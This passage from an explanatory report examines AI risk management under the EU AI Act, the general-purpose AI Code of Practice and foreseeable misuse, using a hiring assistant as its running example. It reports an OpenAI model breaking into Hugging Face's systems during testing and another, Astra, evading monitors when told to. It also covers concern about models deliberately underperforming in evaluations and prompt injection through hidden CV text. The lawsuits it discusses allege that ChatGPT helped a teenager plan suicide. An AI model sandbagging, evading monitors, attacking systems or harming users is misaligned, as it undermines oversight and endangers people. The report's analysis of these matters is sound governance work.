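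Article 9 requires a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges it. In practice, the provider decides first, as makers of medical devices do, and an authority or court may disagree later. Applicants have no formal role in the decision. However, CEN-CENELEC's draft adds an outside standard, the generally acknowledged state of the art, meaning accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research. If most competing products give wrongly low scores to only 0.2% of applicants, the provider will find it hard to defend a rate of 1%, even if its own criteria allow it.

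If a residual risk is still too high after every practicable control, ISO 14971 lets the maker weigh it against the benefits of the device. This test makes sense in medicine because the patient who bears the risk usually also gets the benefit. In hiring, however, the employer saves time while the rejected applicant bears the loss. A provider that borrows the test should therefore count only benefits to applicants, such as faster replies or fewer wrongful rejections than recruiters would make unaided. Otherwise, saving employers enough time could justify almost any number of lost interviews.

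### Review, use and the 32-stage lifecycle

Before release, the provider reviews whether it has carried out the plan, whether the overall residual risk is acceptable and whether it has a way to collect information from use. After release, it compares its estimates with actual behaviour. If logs show after six months that recruiters reject 15% of these applicants unread instead of the estimated 5%, the estimate rises from 10 a year to 30, which is above the limit, and the provider has to return to risk control.

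Events at other points in the lifecycle can also restart the risk assessment. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the lifecycle into 32 stages in four layers. It starts a new stage wherever there is a material change in who could attack the system, what is exposed to them or how they could reach it. For example, it separates training on sample answers from training on people's preferences, because an attacker would have to corrupt different data in each case.

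Their model is for security analysis and does not follow the cycle step by step. Applied to the hiring assistant, it shows roughly where the steps recur:

| Layer and stages | What happens in the example | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Data (1.1–1.6) | The provider collects past applications (1.1) and recruiters label them with correct scores (1.4) | Hazard identification, estimation |
| Model (2.1–2.9) | The provider chooses a supplier's model (2.1), evaluates it (2.6) and attacks it to find weaknesses (2.9) | Hazard identification, estimation, testing, control by design |
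| Distribution (3.1–3.5) | The supplier issues an update (3.4) | Testing, residual risk, review |
| Application (4.1–4.12) | The system checks incoming CVs (4.10), staff monitor it (4.6) and collect feedback (4.8), and the provider finally retires it (4.12) | Protective controls, information from use, and a last search for hazards such as leftover applicant data |

The lifecycle is a loop, because feedback from use can become new training data. Batzolis and colleagues worry about attackers who plant false feedback, but ordinary mistakes can enter the training data the same way. If the provider adjusts the assistant to match recruiters' past decisions, each wrongful rejection becomes evidence that the applicant was unsuitable.

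Batzolis and colleagues also mapped 33 provisions from the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 to the layers. Ten of the 11 provisions in the data and model layers shape decisions, such as what data to use. All 22 provisions in the later layers require evidence, such as documentation and logs. A company can therefore have complete paperwork for a system even if nobody outside the company has checked its most important choices. They describe their mapping as interpretive, and it fits the hiring assistant imperfectly. The mapping places Article 9 mainly in the model layer, whereas the software company does most of its risk control in the application layer. The 32 stages also begin with data collection, after the provider has settled the intended purpose and should have set its criteria.

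### Are the probabilities just guesses?

Companies often record risks in a matrix, with bands of probability along one side and severity along the other. The colour of each cell shows whether the risk is acceptable. Critics object that probabilities for language models are often guesses, and that putting them in a matrix makes them look measured.

In the hiring example, suppose the lowest probability band covers everything rarer than one in 1,000 applications. Ten wrongful rejections a year is a rate of one in 2,000, so the risk goes in the green cell. But the plausible range runs from one in 5,000 to about one in 900, and its upper end belongs in the next band. The cell doesn't show this, or distinguish the risk from one a thousand times rarer.

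The objection is well supported when harms are rare. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) notes that people are poor at distinguishing between low probabilities, and that unprecedented events leave no data for checking an estimate. Asking more experts helps only to a limited extent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, warns that AI specialists' probabilities may be less well calibrated than those of practised forecasters. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), concludes that current methods cannot support rigorous, measurable risk thresholds for the most advanced systems.

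Bad incentives make this worse. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a company can get an estimate of zero by not looking for cases if it estimates probability only from the cases it observes. The remedy is to report which rates the data can rule out. If the provider watches recruiters handle 50 low-scoring applications and none is rejected unread, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

The provider can report a range beside each cell of the matrix and give estimates under more than one interpretation, as Gasiola and colleagues recommend. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adds a statement of how strong the knowledge behind each estimate is, which helps managers decide whether to collect more data before going ahead. Where nobody can estimate the probability, under ISO 14971 the maker records the possible consequences and carries them forward into evaluation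 and control, so that a risk of unknown probability is not treated as low.

The objection is much weaker for wrongful rejections than for catastrophes, because 20,000 applications a year soon produce data. The provider's most doubtful figure is the 5% from its trial, which it can replace with a figure from a few months of logs.

### Can the severity of a rights violation be scored?

Gasiola and colleagues give several reasons why harms to fundamental rights are difficult to place on the other side of the matrix. Some are intangible, such as losing control over personal data. People may experience the same interference differently, and its consequences can be hard to trace. There is also no natural unit for measuring these harms. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission said that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

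Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already compare such harms. Judges weigh one right against another, and an EU court once awarded a person €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred their data abroad. A provider could therefore rank harms by severity without giving each a price. But many risk matrices multiply severity scores by probabilities, and the result is meaningless if the scores only rank the harms. For example, scoring a lost interview 2 and systematic discrimination 4 does not show that the second is twice as bad.

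A ranking works better if it considers severity first. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act already classifies systems this way, since it prohibits some practices no matter how rarely they would cause harm. If the provider applied the same idea to its own process, it would need a control for any scenario in which the assistant systematically underrates a protected group, even before anyone knows how often that happens. Article 9 would still require the provider to estimate the risk, but a low probability could no longer cancel out the severity.

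*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) moves further away from fixed scores. It proposes analysing scenarios in which several factors interact, then weighing the benefits of the particular application against the harm. This is closer to how rights work in law, but it gives the assessor more discretion, which is a problem when the assessor is also selling the product.

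Involving the people at risk could limit that discretion. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a guide from the Danish Institute for Human Rights and a partner body. Under this guide, which is for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers must carry out, organisations discuss severity and likelihood with potentially affected people or their representatives. The hiring assistant's provider could do the same when it sets its criteria. People who have returned to work after a career break could say whether they see a lost interview as an inconvenience or as one more rejection in a long series, and the provider could set the severity band accordingly.

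## How is risk assessed when a model has no single intended purpose?

The hiring assistant's provider can treat layoffs as a misuse of the assistant because it has said that the assistant is for recruitment. The supplier of the underlying language model has no single stated purpose to judge misuse against, because it sells the same model for drafting contracts, marking homework and writing software. The supplier cannot list every use, and hardly any use counts as misuse unless its terms forbid it. The Article 9 cycle starts from an intended purpose, so it is hard to apply to such a model.

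The AI Act therefore gives providers of general-purpose models separate duties. Providers of the most advanced models must document them and also assess and reduce "systemic risk". This means risk specific to these models' capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

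The voluntary Code of Practice on these duties dates from July 2025, and Zacherl (2025) reproduces its full text in *Code of Practice*. Zacherl and the others who led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would need it, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. The Commission began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, but providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

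### From named risks to a decision

The Code starts from harms instead of a purpose. Every company that signs the chapter must assess four named risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers
- loss of human control over the model.

The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Discrimination is one example to consider. But a biased CV score would probably not count as a systemic risk, because a much weaker model can just as easily lower a candidate's score for a career break.

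The company first writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce these risks. The framework must include a forecast of when a model will reach the next level of danger. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before release and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission.

For each risk, the company then develops scenarios. For cyberattacks, one scenario might be a small criminal gang using the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software. The analysis combines evidence from outside the model, such as past incidents and expert interviews, with tests of the model itself. Testers must be at least as skilled as the gang at drawing out the model's abilities, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code suggests that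 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must normally run tests too, unless the company looks for qualified ones and finds none.

The company estimates the probability and severity of harm, though a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough. It decides whether the risk is acceptable using tiers defined in advance. The hiring assistant's criterion limited harm to one wrongful rejection per 1,000 applications, whereas a tier describes what a model can do, which is easier to test than the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must describe abilities the model does not yet have. The company must also add a safety margin in case tests miss an ability or safeguards fail.

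Reaching a tier calls for stronger mitigations, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting access to vetted users, but it does not automatically block a release. The company must also protect the model against theft, including by a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must not release the model or develop it further.

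The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office. The report has to justify the decision and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see more than the summary scores.

### When the company must evaluate again

| Point in the lifecycle | What the Code requires |
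|---|---|
| During training and afterwards, at trigger points the company chooses | Lighter evaluations, such as automated tests |
| Before release | Full assessment and Model Report |
| Before releasing a change that materially undermines the earlier justification | New full assessment and updated report |
| After an incident or other development that does the same | New full assessment and updated report within a reasonable time |
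| Every six months, for the company's most capable models on the market | Updated report, based on a full assessment |
| Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework | Review of the framework and of whether the company has followed it |

The Code sets no interval for testing a model during training. A company might test after every doubling of computing power or every month, and it has to justify its choice in the framework. The company can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

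### Who is responsible inside the company

Measure 8.1 of the Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A company meets the measure if it assigns them as follows:

- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board, or to an independent council.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives who run research and products, since their work creates the risk.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products.
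- **Assurance** goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the other arrangements are adequate.

Separating ownership from monitoring matters most when a release is late. A head of product who stands to lose sales should not be the only person judging whether the tests were good enough. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) concentrates on this measure because it needs the most clarification. The report interprets the measure's wording in light of its context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the result into a checklist. It was published 15 months after the Code, so companies had already set up their first arrangements without it.

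### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as the company's public summary under the Code.

The governance framework has three tiers for cyberattacks. A model reaches Tier 3 if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction. The Preparedness Framework defines its Critical level in almost the same words.

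During a hacking test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

A different model, Astra, then did so well in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI reached this conclusion on 6 August and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI acted before it had proof, which is the kind of safety margin that the Code requires.

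OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI assembled 20 newer ones from V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke through a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. The framework doesn't define how many systems count as "many", so OpenAI had to use its judgement and chose the more cautious reading.

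OpenAI released Astra two days later, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted to a small group of testers. The company judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, the predecessor tried to 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to.

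Neither announcement gives a minimum refusal rate for releasing the model. The threshold determined when OpenAI needed stronger safeguards, but the company decided afterwards how strong they had to be.

Measured against the Code, the governance framework has three apparent gaps, although the version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more detail:

- Tier 3 is the highest tier for cyberattacks. Now that Astra has met its definition, no unreached tier is left, and the Code requires at least one.
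- Harmful manipulation has no tiers at all. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. But the Code allows companies to do without tiers only for risks outside the four it names.
- OpenAI plans to decide every six months whether its report needs updating, and will not update it if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exemption does not include that word.

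The framework assigns oversight in the EU to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. Under the Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes the report. If it is right, the company disbanded the team weeks before its first Critical rating.

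### Do thresholds put the effort in the right place?

Developers defend capability thresholds as a way to focus on the worst harms. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* argues that a small number of clear thresholds can each trigger specific commitments. The Astra case partly supports this, because the company stopped work it would otherwise have continued. But the Hugging Face break-in had already led it to pause training and tighten security, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold achieved on its own.

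Critics object that developers write the thresholds themselves and can change them. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, an argument the blogger thezvi called "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Three months after OpenAI's change, the Code made harmful manipulation one of its four named risks. OpenAI's governance framework now has a heading for harmful manipulation but lists no tiers under it.

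Another blog post, ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the 2025 version better than the original but criticized it for not specifying how confident the company must be in its safeguards. Astra's release supports this criticism. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework again as its models reach the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version could be stricter, and a framework does need revising once models have passed its top tier.

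Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved away from yes-or-no thresholds. The policy it adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk, according to the summary in hugobowne's *Section 2*. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A graded judgement can reflect gradual change and cannot run out of tiers. But outsiders will find it harder to show that a company has broken its own rules, because "low" does not commit the company to anything in particular.

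The Code still lets companies write their own risk tiers, but it requires them to explain every change to their framework in a changelog and show the AI Office the updated version.

The complaint about everyday harms is partly an objection to how the law divides the work. OpenAI's governance framework concentrates on severe harm, on a scale similar to California's SB 53. The company also tests for other problems, including how its models respond to teenagers with eating disorders, but the framework has no tiers for these. Article 9 leaves unfair CV scores to the provider of the hiring assistant. This makes sense for harms that depend on the product, but less so for a fault in the model itself. Suppose 50 hiring products use the same model, and its bias against applicants with career breaks causes ten wrongful rejections a year in each. Each provider might accept its own ten, and nobody would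 be responsible for the total of 500.

### What the software company receives, and what it must assess again

The software company may need more than the supplier's standard documentation to understand the model's limits or meet its own legal duties. The Code's Transparency chapter gives the supplier 14 days to answer such a request, though the supplier can protect its trade secrets. If the supplier gives only two weeks' notice of a new model, the answer may not arrive until the day the old model is withdrawn.

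The full Model Report goes to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. Even the full report would be of limited use to the software company, because evidence about bioweapons is of little help in judging how the model treats career breaks. The company must assess everything that depends on its own product, including whether scores are accurate, whether they differ between groups and how recruiters use them, but it does not have to repeat the supplier's tests for systemic risk. If it trains the model further, it may also become the provider of the modified version, with documentation duties limited to the change.

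Some of the supplier's results are a useful starting point. Suppose the hiring assistant runs on Astra, and 200 of the 20,000 applications it receives each year contain hidden instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. At the old rate, seven or eight of the 200 attacks would succeed, and at the new rate fewer than one. But OpenAI generated its attacks with an automated attacker, so the software company still has to test white text in a PDF, using its own PDF reader and instructions.

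The supplier's safeguards can also cause new problems. OpenAI warns that its monitoring of Astra may flag legitimate work as unauthorised behaviour. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when another company's software uses the model, the task stops. If that happened halfway through a batch of CVs, some applicants would have scores and others would not, and the software company would have to make sure recruiters did not read a missing score as a low one.

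## What counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse?

No company can prepare for everything people might do with its product, even when the product has a stated purpose like the hiring assistant's. The AI Act requires companies to prepare only for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) defines.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition starts with "use of an AI system". A recruiter clearly uses the hiring assistant, but it is less clear whether an applicant who uploads a CV does.

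The use must also be "not in accordance with its intended purpose". In the definition that CEN-CENELEC take from the Act, that purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use. Sales material helps define the intended purpose, so a provider's marketing can turn a misuse into an intended use. If the provider promises in a brochure that recruiters need only read the top ten CVs, then reading only those ten is an intended use of the assistant.

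The definition requires only that the misuse "may result" from human behaviour, so it sets no minimum probability. A misuse that one employer in 500 would try can still qualify. Its frequency matters later, when the provider estimates the risk.

The hardest phrase is "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". Recital 65 explains it as behaviour that is readily predictable from the particular system's characteristics and use. "Reasonably" points to an objective standard, which is what a competent provider would have predicted, even if this one did not. CEN-CENELEC add that the behaviour of all types of relevant users counts, so the provider cannot plan only for careful, well-trained recruiters. They also note that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. Article 9, in the European Commission's current text, also requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can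 expect deployers to have.

Finally, misuse can result from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". Suppose an employer connects the assistant to its email software, which automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60. Applicants then lose interviews even though no recruiter has chosen to skip their CVs.

### Where the idea comes from

Most of the AI Act's definition comes from product safety. Guide 51 and ISO 14971 both define foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that readily predictable human behaviour can cause. The Act's main addition is interaction with other systems. ISO 14971 also has notes very similar to the two in the European draft. ISO 12100, a machinery standard, gives examples of behaviour that designers should expect: people lose concentration, take the line of least resistance, or feel pressure to keep a machine running.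 A recruiter who has 300 CVs to review by Friday may behave in similar ways.

Courts reached a similar position through product liability, the law on when makers must compensate people whom their products injure. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), the carmaker argued that collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose. A US appeals court ruled that collisions are foreseeable, so carmakers must take reasonable care to design for them.

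A warning does not always protect a manufacturer from liability. In *Uloth v. City Tank* (1978), a sanitation worker lost a foot in the compacting mechanism of a refuse truck. The highest court in Massachusetts held that if a slight change in design would prevent a serious injury, the designer cannot avoid liability simply by warning of the danger. The AI Act's order of risk controls similarly puts design before information.

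Courts are beginning to treat software similarly. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, US courts in recent decisions have looked at particular features rather than at whether software in general is a product. They consider warnings, defaults, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and alternative designs.

### Four uses of the hiring assistant

The easiest case is a recruiter who rejects applicants by score alone. This is misuse if the instructions require recruiters to read every CV, and almost everyone would call it foreseeable, because skipping CVs saves time and a ranked list makes it tempting.

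A manager who uses the assistant to choose whom to dismiss acts deliberately, but for an ordinary business reason. This use is also easy to predict, because the employer already pays for the software and has its employees' CVs on file. The disagreement is about how much the provider must do. The provider still has its own duty when an employer breaches Article 26 by ignoring the instructions, though it could argue that the employer should answer for the result. The provider could also, at little expense, make the assistant refuse to score anyone who has not applied for an open vacancy.

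Applicants have a strong motive to hide text in their CVs and can do it in about a minute, so this behaviour is foreseeable. It may not be "use", however, because applicants submit data to the assistant without operating it. The draft's note on "relevant users" does not obviously settle this. A broad reading of "use" fits the aim of Article 9 better, since honest applicants lose places to those who cheat either way. The choice of reading makes little practical difference, because Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their output.

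People disagree most about whether reasonably foreseeable misuse includes a thief using a stolen account to extract applicants' personal data. Product-safety engineers have often left crime to security specialists, and people don't treat a stabbing as a design fault in the kitchen knife. But the European draft includes intentional misuse, criminals routinely steal passwords, and the provider can make this kind of theft harder, for example by requiring a second login step or capping downloads.

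This misuse is probably foreseeable too. The provider only has to foresee that someone will eventually log in with a stolen password, even though it cannot predict who the thief will be or which recruiter will type a password into a fake login page. Many disputes about foreseeability depend on how specifically each side describes what happened.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. TechSpot reported that he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

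The complaint by Adam's parents, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". It alleges that ChatGPT helped Adam plan his suicide, and that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, while ChatGPT brought up the subject 1,275 times. The law journal post *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents rely partly on strict liability, which does not require them to prove carelessness. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

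In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by TechSpot. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI noted in the filing that its terms of use require people to follow its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

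The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal (2025).

Defendants often list every possible defence at this stage to avoid losing any, so the list of misuses may not reflect OpenAI's main argument. But the word "unforeseeable" in that list is important because, under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. That will be hard to show if OpenAI had built a system to detect such conversations and the system was detecting them. The referrals to crisis services may help OpenAI more, because they bear on whether ChatGPT caused the death and whether its safeguards were reasonable.

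The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined the Raines' case with similar suits from around California, despite the Raines' opposition, and paused them until a trial judge took over. The suits all allege that the GPT-4o model was defective, according to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs. As of 1 December 2026, it was still an open question whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

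OpenAI makes a narrower argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI may be right about this gunman, but its argument does not settle whether it should have designed ChatGPT on the assumption that some users would be planning violence, which is much easier to predict than one person's plans.

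### Can terms of use make a misuse unforeseeable?

When a company's terms of use ban using its chatbot for self-harm, the ban is evidence that the company foresaw that use, since companies rarely prohibit uses they haven't thought of. Companies can reasonably argue that a user who knowingly breaks a clear rule bears some responsibility, and that a provider cannot supervise everyone. But that argument is about how to share the blame, not whether the misuse was foreseeable.

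Terms of use can also help define a system's intended purpose under the AI Act, and so determine which uses count as misuse. Specific terms may persuade some users to stop misusing the system. A court may reduce the compensation for someone who ignored the terms, although this is harder to justify if the user was a child or in a mental health crisis.

Terms of use are weakest against people who never accepted them. A hiring assistant's terms bind the employer, but an applicant who is denied an interview has usually not seen them.

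### Grok's images of real people

In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. They could do this on the social network X, where the results were often public. xAI's usage policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, but this did not stop them. Reporters had also shown in August 2025 that xAI's video tool would produce topless clips of a celebrity, so the company had good reason to expect this kind of misuse.

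X first restricted Grok's image tool on its social network to paying subscribers, which made users easier to trace but left the function in place. Days later, the company said it would block Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the UK regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into X.

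Women depicted in the images have also brought a proposed class action against xAI. A federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

Article 9 would have been little help here even if it had been in force, because it covers only high-risk systems and a general image generator is not on the Annex III list. EU legislators instead used the Omnibus to add two bans to Article 5 of the Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. These cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have applied to both supplying and using such systems. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of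 worldwide turnover.

Under a ban, authorities don't have to establish whether a company should have foreseen the misuse, but there can be disputes about what the ban covers. For example, a picture of someone in a bikini can be sexualised without being "intimate". It is also unclear how authorities will treat a general image tool whose filters work most of the time.

### Does an incident elsewhere make a misuse foreseeable for everyone?

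If the standard is what a competent provider would predict, a widely reported incident at one company should make similar misuse foreseeable for others. After January 2026, no maker of a photo-editing tool could credibly say it had not thought that people might use the tool to make sexualised images. Being small is not an obvious excuse, since CEN-CENELEC intend their draft for providers of any size.

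Courts may look more closely at what the particular defendant knew. In April 2026, US District Judge Richard Seeborg let a federal suit over two other deaths proceed alongside the California cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports his reasoning that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks known to the defendant. However, California's strict liability for failure to warn also covers risks that a maker could have known from the best scientific knowledge of the time. An incident at a competitor is weaker evidence than a complaint the company itself received, but it can still show that a risk was knowable.

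Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that users can easily get round some of the company's safeguards and that whistleblowers had made the dangers known. Even if OpenAI wins every case, these warnings will make it harder for the company to argue that similar misuse in future was unforeseeable.

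A provider can sensibly limit the misuse it considers from other products to cases where the product has the same feature and its users have the same motive. If applicants put hidden white text in CVs sent to a competitor's screener, the hiring assistant's provider should expect the same, because its assistant also passes text from PDFs to a language model. The Grok images are almost irrelevant to this provider, because its assistant cannot produce pictures.

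### The revised Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 law on defective products and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes explicit that software, including software that runs in the cloud, is a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove that the maker was careless.

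Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. Under a recital, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. Under the same recital, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract, so a clause in the terms of use would not block a claim like the Raines'. A court could still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

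The directive also lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its risk management file, once a claimant has shown a plausible case. Chambers points out that American plaintiffs can already obtain internal tests and risk assessments well before trial. The hiring assistant's provider will still have to document its process under Article 9, and if a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question, the court presumes that it is defective. A lawyer would therefore be wrong to advise the provider to record as few misuses as possible to limit what claimants can obtain.

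Rejected applicants will gain little from the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not by themselves grounds for a claim. An applicant who misses out on an interview because of a wrong score, or whose address is stolen, has to rely on discrimination or data protection law instead.

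## How is foreseeable misuse found and reduced?

The legal standard is what a competent provider would have predicted, so a provider needs methods of predicting misuse that don't depend on one engineer's imagination. Some methods can be used on paper before there is anything to test, while others need a working system or real users. No combination will find every misuse, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* calls listing every possible AI harm intractable.

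### People and their pressures

The simplest method is to list everyone the system affects, what each of them wants and what might tempt them to cut corners. For each likely problem, the provider then writes a misuse case, which is a short story about a person, their motive, the steps they take and the harm that follows.

For example, a consultant at a recruitment agency who earns commission on every candidate she places could upload a candidate's CV to the hiring assistant, read the score, then reword the CV and upload it again until it scores 90. Applicants without an agent would drop down the ranking. Writing out the case in this way also helps identify a possible control, which is to score each application only once.

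SERC (2025), a US systems engineering research centre, lists six critical hazard scenarios for language-model systems, and these scenarios can prompt such stories. Only one mentions a malicious user. The others include unauthorised use, poor output that nobody notices, and users who rely on the system too much or too little.

Misuse cases capture ordinary motives well, but they miss people nobody thought to include and problems that arise when several people each behave sensibly.

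### Guide words and control structures

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, is more systematic. A team divides a process into small steps, writes down what should happen at each one, and applies a fixed set of guide words to find ways each step could go differently. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts the guide words to AI. It includes an exercise in which decision-makers apply them for 90 minutes, without automated help, to find objections that nobody has recorded.

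Here are its six guide words applied to one step in hiring, where a recruiter should read each low-scoring CV before rejecting the applicant:

| Guide word | What could happen instead |
|---|---|
| No | Nobody opens the CV |
| Partial | The recruiter reads only the first page |
| Wrong level | A temporary assistant makes the decision |
| Deferred | The recruiter reads the CV after the rejection email has gone out |
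| Assumed | The recruiter scrolls past, thinking a colleague has already read it |
| As-if | The recruiter treats a score for one vacancy as if it applied to another |

The disabled "reject" button from the earlier example addresses the first and fourth rows but not the rest. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes HAZOP as relatively easy to run and explain. But a team looking at one step at a time can overlook how the steps affect each other.

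System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is common in aviation, concentrates on those connections. It has four steps, as Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) explain in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*. For the hiring assistant they might go like this:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** A suitable applicant loses an interview because the employer's minimum score is too high.
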